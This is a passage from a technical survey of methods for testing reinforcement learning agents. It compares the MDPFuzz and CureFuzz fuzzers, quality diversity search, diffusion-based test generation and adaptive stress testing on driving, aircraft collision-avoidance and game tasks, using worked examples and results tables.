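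This time they gave each method 5,000 test cases instead of a fixed number of hours, and counted the fuzzers' initial sampling towards the total. Slow calculations therefore no longer put the full version at a disadvantage, and it could lose only if coverage guidance led it to less productive test cases.

| | Repaired original code | New implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 4 | 7 |
| Budget | 12 hours, or 24 in CARLA | 5,000 test cases |
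| Repeats | 3 | 5, or 3 in CARLA |
| CARLA | More failures with coverage | 33% more without coverage |
| ACAS Xu | More failures without coverage | 175% more without coverage |
| Other tasks | More failures without coverage in both | Little difference |

The version without coverage found at least as many failures as the full version in all seven tasks. Its lead in ACAS Xu was large, but its results there varied a lot from run to run.

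The two studies disagree about CARLA, and the replication doesn't show why. The capped ratios and partial updates may have made coverage guidance work better than it does with the published formula. The disagreement could also be due to chance, since each version was run three times. If the versions were equally good, all three runs of one would still beat all three of the other one time in ten, because this happens in 2 of the 20 equally likely ways to divide the six results.

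Coverage guidance might also have performed poorly because its settings were badly chosen. To check, Mazouni and Gotlieb tried density thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, then 20 combinations of the number of clouds and the update weight $\gamma$. No combination was best across the tasks, and most differences were small. They conclude that the coverage measure isn't needed and recommend the simpler version.

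The results better support the rest of the method, which mutates seeds with sensitivity and reward as guides. Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks, all but Lunar Lander. All three methods ran the same number of test cases, so speed can't explain the fuzzers' lead. The study didn't test sensitivity and reward separately, so one of them may account for most of the improvement.

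Mazouni and Gotlieb acknowledge that reading the flawed code first could have influenced their own version, and that other tasks or agents might give different results. They also don't extend their conclusion to every kind of coverage guidance, since they tested only one way of measuring coverage, which has known numerical weaknesses.

### Why coverage guidance may not pay

The simplest reason is the time it takes. Suppose that an episode takes $e$ seconds and the guidance adds $g$ seconds. Over a fixed number of hours, the guided fuzzer runs fewer test cases by a factor of

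$$\frac{e + g}{e} = 1 + \frac{g}{e},$$

so each of its test cases has to be more likely to fail by at least this factor. He and colleagues measured how long MDPFuzz spends choosing and assessing each test case, and found 0.855 seconds for the reinforcement learning agent in CARLA and 0.970 in BipedalWalker. At Kang and colleagues' speeds for random testing, a CARLA episode takes 18 seconds and a BipedalWalker episode about 0.1. The guidance would then have to raise the failure rate by only about 5% in CARLA, but about elevenfold in BipedalWalker. The timings come from different computers, so these are rough figures, but the gap between the two tasks is far too large for that to explain it.

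The fuzzer that He and colleagues built also looks for novelty, and needed only 0.008 seconds in CARLA and 0.011 seconds in BipedalWalker. Novelty can therefore be measured quickly, so long computing time is mainly a drawback of the mixture models.

Pang and colleagues describe the overhead of MDPFuzz as modest. Its own calculations took 0.55 of the 12 hours in CARLA, 3.79 hours in BipedalWalker, and 9.15 hours in ACAS Xu when the aircraft simulation ran faster than real time. In the replication, overhead took a third of the time even in CARLA. Different hardware may account for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that a test case kept for its unfamiliar path also needs a sensitivity estimate, which requires running at least one extra episode, and in CARLA that is the slow part.

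Running time can't explain the new implementation's results, since every method there ran the same number of test cases. The other problem is that an unfamiliar path isn't necessarily dangerous. If a mutation turns the agent's car slightly on an empty road, the car may follow a path that no earlier episode took and still arrive without difficulty. In ordinary software, a bug in a line of code can't cause a failure until that line runs, so a fuzzer has to reach new code to find the bugs in it. Agents have no such link between new paths and new failures, because an agent may next fail a few centimetres from a path it has followed hundreds of times.

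Harmless seeds also make useful ones less likely to be selected. In the earlier example, the seed with a car in the next lane had an 80% chance of selection. Suppose MDPFuzz adds 20 seeds because their paths are unfamiliar, and each has a sensitivity of 8. The sensitivities now add up to 260, and the promising seed's chance falls to 31%, even though none of the new seeds is more promising than an empty road.

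More recent tests of the whole method give mixed results. Lin and colleagues counted how many test cases each method needed to find its first failure, using agents that failed in fewer than 0.3% of random episodes. They repeated each test 20 times and report these averages:

| Task | MDPFuzz | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 2,341 test cases, 466 s | 492 test cases, 15 s |
| Lunar Lander | 616 test cases, 93 s | 533 test cases, 13 s |
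| MountainCar | 96 test cases, 4.7 s | 2,177 test cases, 10 s |
| Humanoid, a simulated walking robot | 1,268 test cases, 400 s | 1,261 test cases, 393 s |

MDPFuzz did worst in Cart Pole, where it needed nearly five times as many test cases as random testing to find a failure. All successful episodes there earn the same reward, so sensitivity and reward give MDPFuzz almost no guidance, and it depends largely on coverage. Both fuzzers beat random testing in Cart Pole in the replication, but the replication counted all the failures in 5,000 test cases. A fuzzer with a flat reward may be slow to find its first failure but quick to find others nearby, once a small change to a seed has caused a failure and given that seed a high sensitivity.

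In MountainCar, MDPFuzz needed an average of only 96 test cases to find a failure, but that figure can't include the 2,000 random cases that Lin and colleagues gave it before each run, all of which the agent had passed. Counting those, the total is about the same as for random testing. The agent failed in 56 of 100,000 random episodes, so a tester who ran 2,000 random cases to prepare the fuzzer would have about a two-in-three chance of finding a failure before the fuzzing began.

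Comparisons between studies also depend on which version of MDPFuzz each one used. Kang and colleagues chose an updated version, citing the replication, and they credit that version's success largely to its speed. Their results therefore don't support the 2022 version's coverage measure.

Some kind of coverage guidance may still be useful, because a count of failures gives little indication of how different they are. Mazouni and Gotlieb plotted the failures from each method on a two-dimensional map. In CARLA and Coop Navi, the failures from random testing were widely spread, while those from both fuzzers were concentrated in a few clusters, even though the full version searches for unfamiliar paths. MDPFuzz looks for novelty among all the episodes it runs, most of which are harmless. A tester who wants a wider range of failures probably needs a fuzzer that compares failures with each other.

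## Searching for different kinds of failure

Four methods from 2023 and 2024 look for variety as well as danger, but they disagree about what makes an episode new.

| Method | What makes an episode new |
|---|---|
| CureFuzz | The agent passes through unfamiliar states |
| SeqDivFuzz | The path so far doesn't resemble earlier paths |
| Quality diversity testing | The agent behaves differently on measures that the tester chose |
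| Generative testing | The episode ends in an unfamiliar state |

### Why near-copies tell a developer little

Suppose a fuzzer reports 1,000 collisions from the street example. In 990 of them the agent brakes too late for a car that cuts in, and in the other ten it drives into a fence. Watching them all would take about 33 hours at two minutes each. A developer who watched a random 20 would have about an 82% chance of missing every fence collision.

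Near-copies of a failure have some use. A few dozen late-braking collisions would show the range of gaps and speeds that is dangerous, but more of them would add almost nothing.

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons to look for varied failures: they help developers improve the agent, they show the range of wrong decisions it can make, and their spread gives a rough idea of how thorough the testing was.

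However, varied starting conditions don't guarantee varied faults. An agent may make the same mistake, such as braking late, on twenty different streets and in different weather. It may also start twice from almost the same spot, hit the car in front the first time and swerve into a fence the second. A fuzzer that counts different starting conditions would favour the late-braking cases, while one that counts different outcomes would favour the two distinct crashes.

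### CureFuzz: novelty as a prediction error

CureFuzz, from He and colleagues, measures novelty in about a hundredth of a second. Like MDPFuzz, it begins with a pool of random starting states and outputs a list of those that lead to failure. The main difference is that it replaces the mixture models with two small neural networks of identical structure.

One network, the target, gets random weights that never change. Its outputs have no meaning. The other, the predictor, learns to reproduce those outputs for every state the agent passes through. The novelty of a state $s$ is the squared difference between the two:

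$$N(s) = \lVert T(s) - P(s) \rVert^2$$

When the agent's car first drifts towards the kerb, the target might output 0.7 for that state and the predictor 0.1, so the novelty, their squared difference, is 0.36. After fifty similar drives, the predictor might output 0.65, and the novelty would fall to 0.0025. The predictor's error is large only for states unlike those it has learned from, so CureFuzz never has to store or search through old paths. An episode's novelty is the average novelty of its states.

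The idea comes from random network distillation, a technique that encourages agents to explore during training. He and colleagues write in their introduction that their version predicts the states that will follow, but their algorithm predicts only what the target network will output for states that have already occurred. This is an advantage in random traffic, because nobody can predict which way another car will turn, but the predictor can learn the target's outputs for both turns.

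CureFuzz combines novelty with two other quantities to score each seed:

$$E(s) = e^{-a r} + e^{b i} + c\,r'$$

- $r$ is the agent's total reward in the seed's episode. A lower reward gives a higher score.
- $i$ is the novelty of the episode.
- $r'$ is the distance between the final state of that episode and the final state after a small change to the seed. He and colleagues call this "robustness", although a high value means that the outcome is easily upset.
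- $a$, $b$ and $c$ are scaling factors.

As in MDPFuzz, a seed's chance of selection is proportional to its score. With $a = 0.01$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, a pool of three seeds might look like this (the values are made up):

| Seed | $r$ | $i$ | $r'$ | The three terms | Score | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 200 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.14 + 1.05 + 0.1 | 1.29 | 14% |
| Car 12 metres ahead in the next lane | 190 | 0.2 | 19 | 0.15 + 1.22 + 1.9 | 3.27 | 35% |
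| Unfamiliar roundabout | 195 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.14 + 4.48 + 0.2 | 4.82 | 51% |

The roundabout seed is picked half the time, even though the agent did well there and a small change made little difference. MDPFuzz would rarely pick such a seed, because it picks seeds only by their sensitivity to small changes.

The scaling factors need to suit the task's range of rewards. As long as rewards are positive, the first term lies between 0 and 1, so in this example a drive that scored only 50 would gain 0.61 from it. In a task where bad episodes score −500, the same scaling factor makes the first term about 148, so the other two terms hardly matter.

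CureFuzz keeps or discards each test case by the same rule as MDPFuzz, except that an episode counts as new when its novelty is above a threshold. In the published pseudocode, CureFuzz calculates an episode's novelty only once, when the episode runs. A seed that was new in the first hour may therefore keep its high novelty score after similar episodes have become common.

#### What CureFuzz found

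He and colleagues tested the same five models as Pang and colleagues. They gave each fuzzer 12 hours after the initial random sampling and ran everything five times. They compared CureFuzz with MDPFuzz and with a method they call G-Model, citing the paper in which Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it, *Generative Model-Based Testing on Decision-Making Policies*. The average numbers of failures were:

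| Model under test | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning driver in CARLA | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| Imitation-trained driver in CARLA | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

CureFuzz found the most failures in every case except Coop Navi. Removing the novelty measure cut the number of failures it found by 84% for the reinforcement learning driver and by 44% in BipedalWalker, so CureFuzz seems to depend heavily on novelty.

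To measure variety, the team divided the range of each number in the state into equal bins, which makes a grid, and counted the cells that contained at least one failure. For the reinforcement learning driver in CARLA, the counts were:

| Bins per number | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 30.2 |
| 100 | 29.8 | 20.6 | 89.4 |

CureFuzz found three times as many kinds of failure as MDPFuzz on the finest grid, and almost the same number on the coarsest. It clearly found more variations, but these figures don't show whether it found many more broadly different failures. The measure wasn't useful in BipedalWalker, because every failure counted as a different kind.

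The novelty measure also increased the number of kinds of failure mostly by increasing the number of failures. Without it, CureFuzz found 46 failures in CARLA, which fell into about 27 cells of the finest grid. With it, CureFuzz found 295 failures in 89 cells, so the number of cells per failure dropped from about 0.6 to 0.3.

He and colleagues explain G-Model's lead in Coop Navi by pointing out that its collisions cluster near the edges of the permitted area, while CureFuzz's are more spread out. But their grid counts don't suggest that G-Model's collisions were more alike. On the finest setting they counted 185 kinds for G-Model and 85 for CureFuzz, and on the coarsest, 105 and 84.

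CureFuzz's lead is hard to interpret because the study didn't include random testing for comparison. The team also ran the original MDPFuzz code before Mazouni and Gotlieb found bugs in it, so MDPFuzz may have performed worse than it should have. When Kang and colleagues later compared CureFuzz with a random tester, CureFuzz found fewer failures in all three of their tasks. Kang and colleagues blame strict limits on how long a seed stays in use, although the pseudocode in He and colleagues' paper never removes a seed.

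### SeqDivFuzz: stopping familiar runs early

CureFuzz evaluates an episode only after it ends, whereas SeqDivFuzz, published by Wang and colleagues in 2023, does so while the agent is still driving. It compares the agent's path with a collection of paths from earlier episodes. If the path is similar to an earlier one, SeqDivFuzz stops the episode and uses the time saved to test other seeds from its pool.

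The comparison uses a Siamese network, which is two copies of one neural network with the same weights. Each copy turns a path into a short list of numbers, and the distance between the two lists measures how different the paths are. The network learns to give similar paths nearby lists and different paths distant ones. It can learn to treat two late swerves as alike even if one happens half a second after the other, while a direct comparison of the states at each moment would treat them as quite different.

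As Kang and colleagues describe it, SeqDivFuzz samples a set of reference paths, which it calls golden sequences. It compares the current path with them and uses "k-voting" to decide whether the run should continue. The street example shows how such a vote could work (the values are made up). Four seconds into a drive, the fuzzer compares the path with five golden sequences and counts any distance below 0.3 as a match:

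| Golden sequence | Distance | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady drive on an empty road | 0.9 | No |
| Gentle braking behind a van | 0.2 | Yes |
| Late braking, then arrival | 0.1 | Yes |
| Swerve towards the kerb | 0.8 | No |
| Firm braking for a car cutting in | 0.15 | Yes |

If the rule is to stop after three matches, this run ends at four seconds. Requiring several matches prevents a single misleading comparison from stopping a run. Raising the number to four would let more runs finish but save less time.

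#### The risk of stopping too soon

Suppose early stopping saves a share $u$ of the simulator's time but loses a share $\ell$ of the failures, because they would have happened after the fuzzer stopped the run. Over a fixed number of hours, the number of failures found changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - \ell}{1 - u}.$$

The method finds more failures overall only if $\ell$ is smaller than $u$. For example, if the fuzzer stops 60% of runs halfway through, it saves 30% of the time and can run 43% more test cases. But it finds fewer failures overall if more than 30% of failures would have happened in the parts it skipped.

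This ignores the time the comparisons take, which is considerable in practice. SeqDivFuzz was by far the slowest of Kang and colleagues' fuzzers in BipedalWalker. Early stopping helps most when episodes are long and slow, as in CARLA or PX4.

SeqDivFuzz could miss many failures by stopping drives early, because dangerous drives often look like safe ones until the last moment. In the example used for MDPFuzz, the agent brakes late but arrives when the neighbouring car starts 11.4 metres ahead, and may collide when it starts 11.0 metres ahead. The first four seconds of the two drives would be almost the same. If the 11.4-metre drive is among the golden sequences, SeqDivFuzz may stop the 11.0-metre drive just before the collision.

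Some of these lost failures don't matter. If the golden sequences already include a late-braking collision, another would be a near-copy. SeqDivFuzz can lose many failures and still find as many kinds, so the total number of failures can understate how well it works.

A tester could estimate how many failures are missed by stopping runs early by letting a random sample of the stopped runs finish. If 300 of them finish without a failure, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of stopped runs that would have failed. That bound is loose for an agent like the two-legged walker, which fails in only 1.6% of random episodes, so a tester might want 3,000 such runs, which would lower the bound to 0.1%.

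#### Stopping runs that look safe

*Fuzz Testing for Sequential Decision-making Model with Intervening Inert Sequences* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents IIFuzzing, a fuzzer that also stops runs early, but for a different reason. It learns patterns in the agent's decisions, predicts which runs will end without a failure, and stops those. In the street example, it should let the 11.0-metre drive continue if late braking has often led to collisions, even if the path looks familiar.

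Across four test configurations, IIFuzzing found 16.7% to 54.5% more failures than recent fuzzers in the same time, and Wu and colleagues report that the failures were also more varied. If the whole gain came from running more test cases, the formula above implies that IIFuzzing saved at least 14% to 35% of the testing time, and more if it missed any failures. But the predictor learns from earlier episodes, so it is most likely to be wrong about kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

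### Quality diversity: one test case for each kind of behaviour

Mazouni and colleagues measure novelty without neural networks. They use quality diversity optimisation, a family of search methods that robotics researchers developed to find many ways of doing a task, such as different routes out of a maze. These methods normally keep the best solution of each kind. For testing, the team reversed this and kept the starting state from which the agent earned the lowest reward.

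The tester first chooses two measures of behaviour and divides each into ranges, which makes a grid called an archive. The search then works as follows:

1. Run the agent from random starting states.
2. For each episode, record the two measures, the total reward and the oracle's verdict.
3. Find the cell that matches the two measures. If it is empty, put the test case there. If it is occupied, keep whichever test case has the lower reward.
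4. Pick test cases from the archive, mutate them and return to step 2.

The output is the archive itself, from which the tester can pull out the cells that hold failures.

#### An archive filling up

In the street example, a tester might measure the agent's hardest braking and the car's largest drift from the centre of its lane. Seven test cases could change a small archive like this (the values are made up):

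| Test case | Hardest braking | Largest drift | Reward | Effect on the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gentle | 0.2 m | 200 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | Firm | 0.3 m | 192 | Fills an empty cell |
| 3 | Gentle | 0.1 m | 185 | Replaces test case 1 |
| 4 | Firm | 0.4 m | 195 | None, since 192 is lower |
| 5 | Hard | 0.7 m | 170 | Fills an empty cell |
| 6 | Hard | 1.4 m | 50 (collision) | Fills an empty cell |
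| 7 | Hard | 1.6 m | 60 (collision) | None, since 50 is lower |

The archive now holds four test cases:

| | Drift under 0.5 m | Drift of 0.5 to 1 m | Drift over 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gentle braking** | Test case 3 (185) | Empty | Empty |
| **Firm braking** | Test case 2 (192) | Empty | Empty |
| **Hard braking** | Empty | Test case 5 (170) | Test case 6 (50, collision) |

If the fuzzer ran 500 more drives like test case 6, the archive would still hold only one drive of that kind. MAP-Elites, the best-known method of this kind, usually picks at random among the filled cells, so it picks a common type of behaviour no more often than a rare one. The bookkeeping also takes almost no computation, since placing a test case requires only two measurements and one comparison.

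The archive can lose failures, however, because it selects test cases by reward, not by whether the oracle reports a failure. A safe stop behind a broken-down lorry can receive a lower reward than a collision further down the street. If the car brakes equally hard and drifts equally far in both, the archive keeps the safe stop and discards the collision. A tester should therefore also save every failure in a separate list.

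#### Results on three tasks

Mazouni and colleagues compared two quality diversity methods with MDPFuzz and random testing. One was MAP-Elites, with an archive of 50 by 50 cells. The other was Novelty Search, which ignores reward and looks only for unfamiliar behaviour. Each method ran 5,000 test cases on each task, and the team repeated everything ten times. Compared with random testing, the numbers of failures were:

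| | Lunar Lander | BipedalWalker | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | Up to 206% more | 30% more | Up to 12% more |
| Novelty Search | Up to 152% more | 56% more | 23% fewer |
| MDPFuzz | About the same | 17% more | 27% fewer |

Only MAP-Elites beat random testing on all three tasks. Novelty Search sometimes did better, but its results varied so much from run to run that the team advises against relying on it. In Mazouni and Gotlieb's replication, MDPFuzz only matched random testing on Lunar Lander. MAP-Elites' success there suggests that guidance can help on that task, at least when the search targets varied behaviour as well as low reward.

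The evidence for greater variety is weaker. The team measured variety by counting the archive cells that contained a failure. In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more cells than random testing did, and Novelty Search in 138% more. In the other two tasks, none of the methods differed significantly from random testing. Even in Lunar Lander, the number of failing cells grew roughly in line with the number of failures, so MAP-Elites seems to have found more kinds of failure largely by finding more failures.

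The result reversed when the team compared the final states of the failed landings, where failures from the quality diversity methods were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. They attribute this to the craft first touching down in many places and at many speeds, which the archive recorded as different behaviour, and then sliding into the same edge of the landscape. These count as many failures if the fault lies in the landing, but as one if it lies in what the agent does afterwards.

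#### Choosing what to measure

In Lunar Lander, the two measures were the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. In Taxi, they were the number of actions needed to pick up the passenger and the number needed to drop them off. Someone who knew the task had to come up with these measures.

A poor choice of measurements hides failures. In the archive above, an agent that hits a car cutting in from the left and an agent that swerves into a fence on the right would both brake hard and drift by more than a metre, so they would share a cell and the archive would keep only one. If the tester replaced the size of the drift with its direction, the two would go into separate cells.

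Mazouni and colleagues tested how much the choice of measures matters by trying four pairs in BipedalWalker, combining features such as the robot's distance from the goal, the angle of its body and the force on its joints. MAP-Elites found 11.5% to 30% more failures than random testing, depending on the pair. Novelty Search's results varied more, from 90% more failures than random testing to about 20% fewer. Novelty Search relies entirely on the measures, whereas MAP-Elites also uses reward.

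He et al. left DeepHyperion, an earlier program that also fills a grid of behaviours, out of their comparison because they had no ready-made measures for their tasks and didn't feel expert enough to design them.

The team fixed all random events, so each test case always produced the same path and belonged in one cell. That might not hold in CARLA with unpredictable traffic, where the same starting state could lead to gentle braking in one run and a collision in the next. In a later journal article, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues extend the method to random tasks and use the randomness to define general behaviour measures that need no knowledge of the task. They conclude that quality diversity increases the variety of failures without significantly reducing their number, a more modest claim than the gains reported in 2024.

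### Generative testing: building new test cases from noise

Li and colleagues' method, called the G-Model in He and colleagues' comparison, builds complete test cases with a diffusion model instead of mutating seeds. Diffusion models are the type of neural network behind many image generators. According to Ministry of Testing's *Diffusion Models*, they learn to reverse a gradual process of adding noise.

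For an image generator, the noise blurs a photograph until only random dots remain. Here it scrambles the list of numbers that describes a starting state. If $x_0$ is an ordinary test case, then in the usual form of the method its noisy version after $t$ steps is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise from a bell curve and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the steps go on. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$, and learns to estimate the noise $\varepsilon$.

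Suppose one number in the test case is the gap to the neighbouring car, scaled to 0.8. At a step where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, with noise of −1, the noisy value is $0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.87 = -0.47$. If the network correctly estimates the noise as −1, removing the noise and rescaling recovers the original value, $(-0.47 + 0.87)/0.5 = 0.8$. To create a new test case, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it estimates at each step.

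The network processes all the numbers together, so it can learn how they depend on one another. If no two cars overlap in the training examples, they will rarely overlap in the new test cases. A random mutation doesn't account for these dependencies, so it may move one car on top of another. Li and colleagues therefore say that the generator keeps test cases practical and valid and adapts easily to different tasks.

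A model trained this way produces only ordinary situations, in which a good agent seldom fails. The second half of the method changes that:

1. Train the model on ordinary test cases.
2. Generate new test cases and run the agent from each.
3. Save the failures, and compare the final state of every episode with earlier final states.
4. Adjust the model so that it produces more test cases with unfamiliar endings, then return to step 2.

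The search for new endings can conflict with the need for realistic test cases. The more the generated cases differ from ordinary ones, the less the model's training guarantees that they are realistic. The tester still has to check that each failure was avoidable.

Comparing only the final states is quick because the fuzzer handles one state per episode instead of a hundred. He et al. object that this ignores everything that happened earlier in the episode. An agent that brakes late at twenty different points along a street produces twenty different final states from one fault. An agent that brakes late in one episode and misjudges a bend in another may end up against the same fence both times, and the method would treat the second failure as a repeat of the first.

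Li and colleagues tested their method, G-Model, on five benchmarks covering driving, aircraft collision avoidance and games. They report that it found more varied and more influential failures than the best earlier methods. The results of He and colleagues only partly agree. G-Model found more failures than MDPFuzz for four of their five models, all except ACAS Xu. For the reinforcement learning driver in CARLA, however, those failures fell into fewer cells than MDPFuzz's on all three grids. The grids may measure a different kind of variety from the one G-Model searches for.

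The main drawback is that the model must be retrained in every round, which is why He and colleagues left G-Model out of their timing comparison. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) presents a diffusion method, HyNeA, that avoids large-scale retraining by making a separate small adjustment for each test case. HyNeA tests vision models, which process only one image per test. Testing an agent in CARLA would still mean waiting for the simulator in each round.

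### Searching for danger and variety at once

CureFuzz adds danger and novelty into a single score, so the scaling factors affect whether a very unfamiliar seed outranks a dangerous one. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) treat the two as separate goals. Their tool, INDAGO-Nexus, extends INDAGO, which looked only for failures.

INDAGO-Nexus estimates how likely each test case is to fail and how different it is from the others. It prefers test cases that no other one beats on both counts, a set known as the Pareto front. Suppose there are three candidates (the values are made up):

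| Candidate | Estimated chance of failure | Difference from other test cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Candidate B is more dangerous and more unusual than C, so the tool discards C. It keeps both A and B because A is more dangerous and B is more unusual. The tool doesn't have to weigh danger against variety until the end, when it picks from the Pareto front.

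Bartlett and colleagues tested a humanoid walker, a driving agent and a parking agent. On average, INDAGO-Nexus found up to 83% more unique failures than INDAGO for the driving agent and up to 40% more for the parking agent, and it reduced the time to find a failure by up to 67% across all three. These figures are the best results from several ways of measuring difference and of picking from the front, so a tester who chose one setting in advance might gain less.

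*Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (2024) uses a large language model to guide its search for scenarios. It names low efficiency and limited variety as the main weaknesses of existing methods. *DiCriTest* (2025) aims to generate scenarios that are both varied and dangerous. Its review of earlier methods says that diffusion models cover a wider range of scenarios than other generators.

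## Disturbing the agent during an episode and predicting where it will fail

A fuzzer that changes only the starting state can't make a pedestrian step off the kerb six seconds into a drive, just after the agent has decided not to brake. It also can't time a gust to hit a drone as it passes a pillar, or cut the GPS signal for two seconds during a descent.

A tester can script one such event in advance, but choosing a disturbance at every step means searching far more possibilities. With three options at each of 100 steps, there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ sequences.

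### Keeping the history possible

Pang and colleagues avoided mid-episode changes because such changes can create sequences of states that could not occur. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) make a related objection in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They argue that attacks that alter an agent's states or actions often produce unrealistic situations, and that these attacks test whether the agent withstands interference, not whether its policy meets the safety requirements.

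Both objections are strongest when the tester overwrites the state directly. A disturbance that acts through the simulator's own physics leaves a history that could have happened:

| Hazard | Possible disturbance | Impossible edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gust | Push the drone with a force for half a second | Move the drone two metres sideways |
| Late pedestrian | Change her walking speed within human limits | Place her in front of the car |
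| Sensor dropout | Repeat the last GPS reading for two seconds | Change the drone's true position to match a false reading |

However, a possible sequence of events can still be too unlikely to be useful to an engineer. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that an oncoming car can always swerve into the agent's lane at the last moment. A tester who can choose any possible disturbance will nearly always find a failure, so the search also has to consider how likely each disturbance is.

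### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a second learner acts as an adversary. It watches the simulation, chooses a disturbance at each step and tries to make the system under test fail. The tester supplies a probability model $p(x_t \mid s_t)$, which gives the likelihood of disturbance $x_t$ when the simulation is in state $s_t$. The adversary looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

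$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E,$$

where $T$ is the final step and $E$ is the set of failure states.

Reinforcement learning adds rewards instead of multiplying them, so the adversary's reward for each disturbance is the logarithm of that disturbance's likelihood. At the end of the episode, the adversary receives a bonus $R_E$ if there was a failure. Otherwise it receives a penalty of $d$, the miss distance, which measures how far the episode was from a failure.

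Suppose that a pedestrian is crossing the street and the agent plans to pass behind her. Once a second for five seconds, the adversary decides what she does next. In the tester's model she keeps walking with probability 0.9, pauses with probability 0.099 and runs back with probability 0.001. With a bonus of 100, three paths would score as follows (the values are made up):

| Path | Outcome | Likelihood | Sum of logarithms | Total reward |
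|---|---|---|---|---|
| She pauses twice and is still in the lane | Collision | 0.0071 | −4.9 | 95.1 |
| She runs back in the last second | Collision | 0.0007 | −7.3 | 92.7 |
| She keeps walking | The car misses her by 3 metres | 0.59 | −0.5 | −3.5 |

The collision with two pauses scores higher because it is about 11 times as likely as the one where the pedestrian runs back. It is probably also more useful to an engineer, since pedestrians often hesitate. The size of the bonus also matters, because with no bonus the two collisions would score −4.9 and −7.3, and the adversary would score highest by letting her cross safely.

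According to *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), the method needs a simulator that can return to a chosen starting state, advance one step under a chosen disturbance, and report how probable that step was and whether a failure has occurred. The tester can treat the system under test as a black box but needs a realistic probability model of the disturbances. For example, if the model rules out a pedestrian turning back, the adversary can't find collisions that involve this behavior.

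### Stress testing an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, from the same family as the ACAS Xu system in the fuzzing studies. The version they tested advises pilots to climb or descend. It is not a reinforcement learning agent, but the method still applies because the adversary treats the system as a black box.

The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres while no advisory was active. Pilots obeyed the first advisory after five seconds and any later one after three. A failure was a near mid-air collision, with two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

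The prototype was a compiled program whose internal state the adversary could not read or restore. The adversary therefore chose a random-number seed at each step, which the simulator used to draw the pilots' manoeuvres. Replaying the same seeds in order from the start brings the simulation back to the same point.

The adversary picked the list using Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of choices by running one simulation after another. The search favors branches that have led to high rewards, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried.

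| Search | Starting encounters | Simulations for each | Encounters with a near collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| Three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails but the older system, TCAS, doesn't | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
| TCAS fails but ACAS X doesn't | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

In one failure with two aircraft, they crossed in altitude after the advisory but before the pilots reacted, and one pilot then began to climb towards the other aircraft from below. In several failures with three aircraft, all three received the same advice and gained no vertical separation. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, so each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this design weakness, but the search found it without any hint of where to look.

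The team drew starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble and then searched for the worst outcome from each, so the 18% and 25% are not failure rates. Lee and colleagues judged most of the two-aircraft failures to be extremely rare in practice. A search that finds no failure may still have missed one.

In a comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found no near collisions, while the tree search found more as its time increased, but the comparison kept each starting encounter fixed. In a separate set of almost six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision about once in 5,700. At that rate, the 200,000 simulations that produced the 18 two-aircraft failures would have contained about 35 near collisions. This is a rough check because the set-ups differ, but random testing may do much better when the starting positions vary too. The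 tree search is more clearly useful for finding the most likely failure from a given start.

The last two rows of the table come from a variant that runs two systems side by side and rewards the adversary when only one fails. This resembles Kang and colleagues' check with a second agent, except that the search targets such cases from the start. The other system's survival doesn't prove that the failure was avoidable. Once the two systems give different advice, the same random-number seed can produce different pilot manoeuvres in the two simulations, so the surviving system may have faced manoeuvres that were easier to handle.

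### Applying the method to driving

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and replaced the tree search with a neural network that learns which disturbances to choose. The network was more efficient than the tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur. Efficiency matters in CARLA because, at 18 seconds an episode, 2,000 simulations from a single starting state would take ten hours.

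*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the adversary tends to find failures that no driver could have avoided, and tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly. The original reward doesn't discourage either. If the tester counts every contact as a failure, the adversary earns the full bonus even when a pedestrian walks into the side of a moving car. Corso and colleagues added knowledge about driving to the search and found a larger and more varied set of failures, but someone has to supply this knowledge for each new task.

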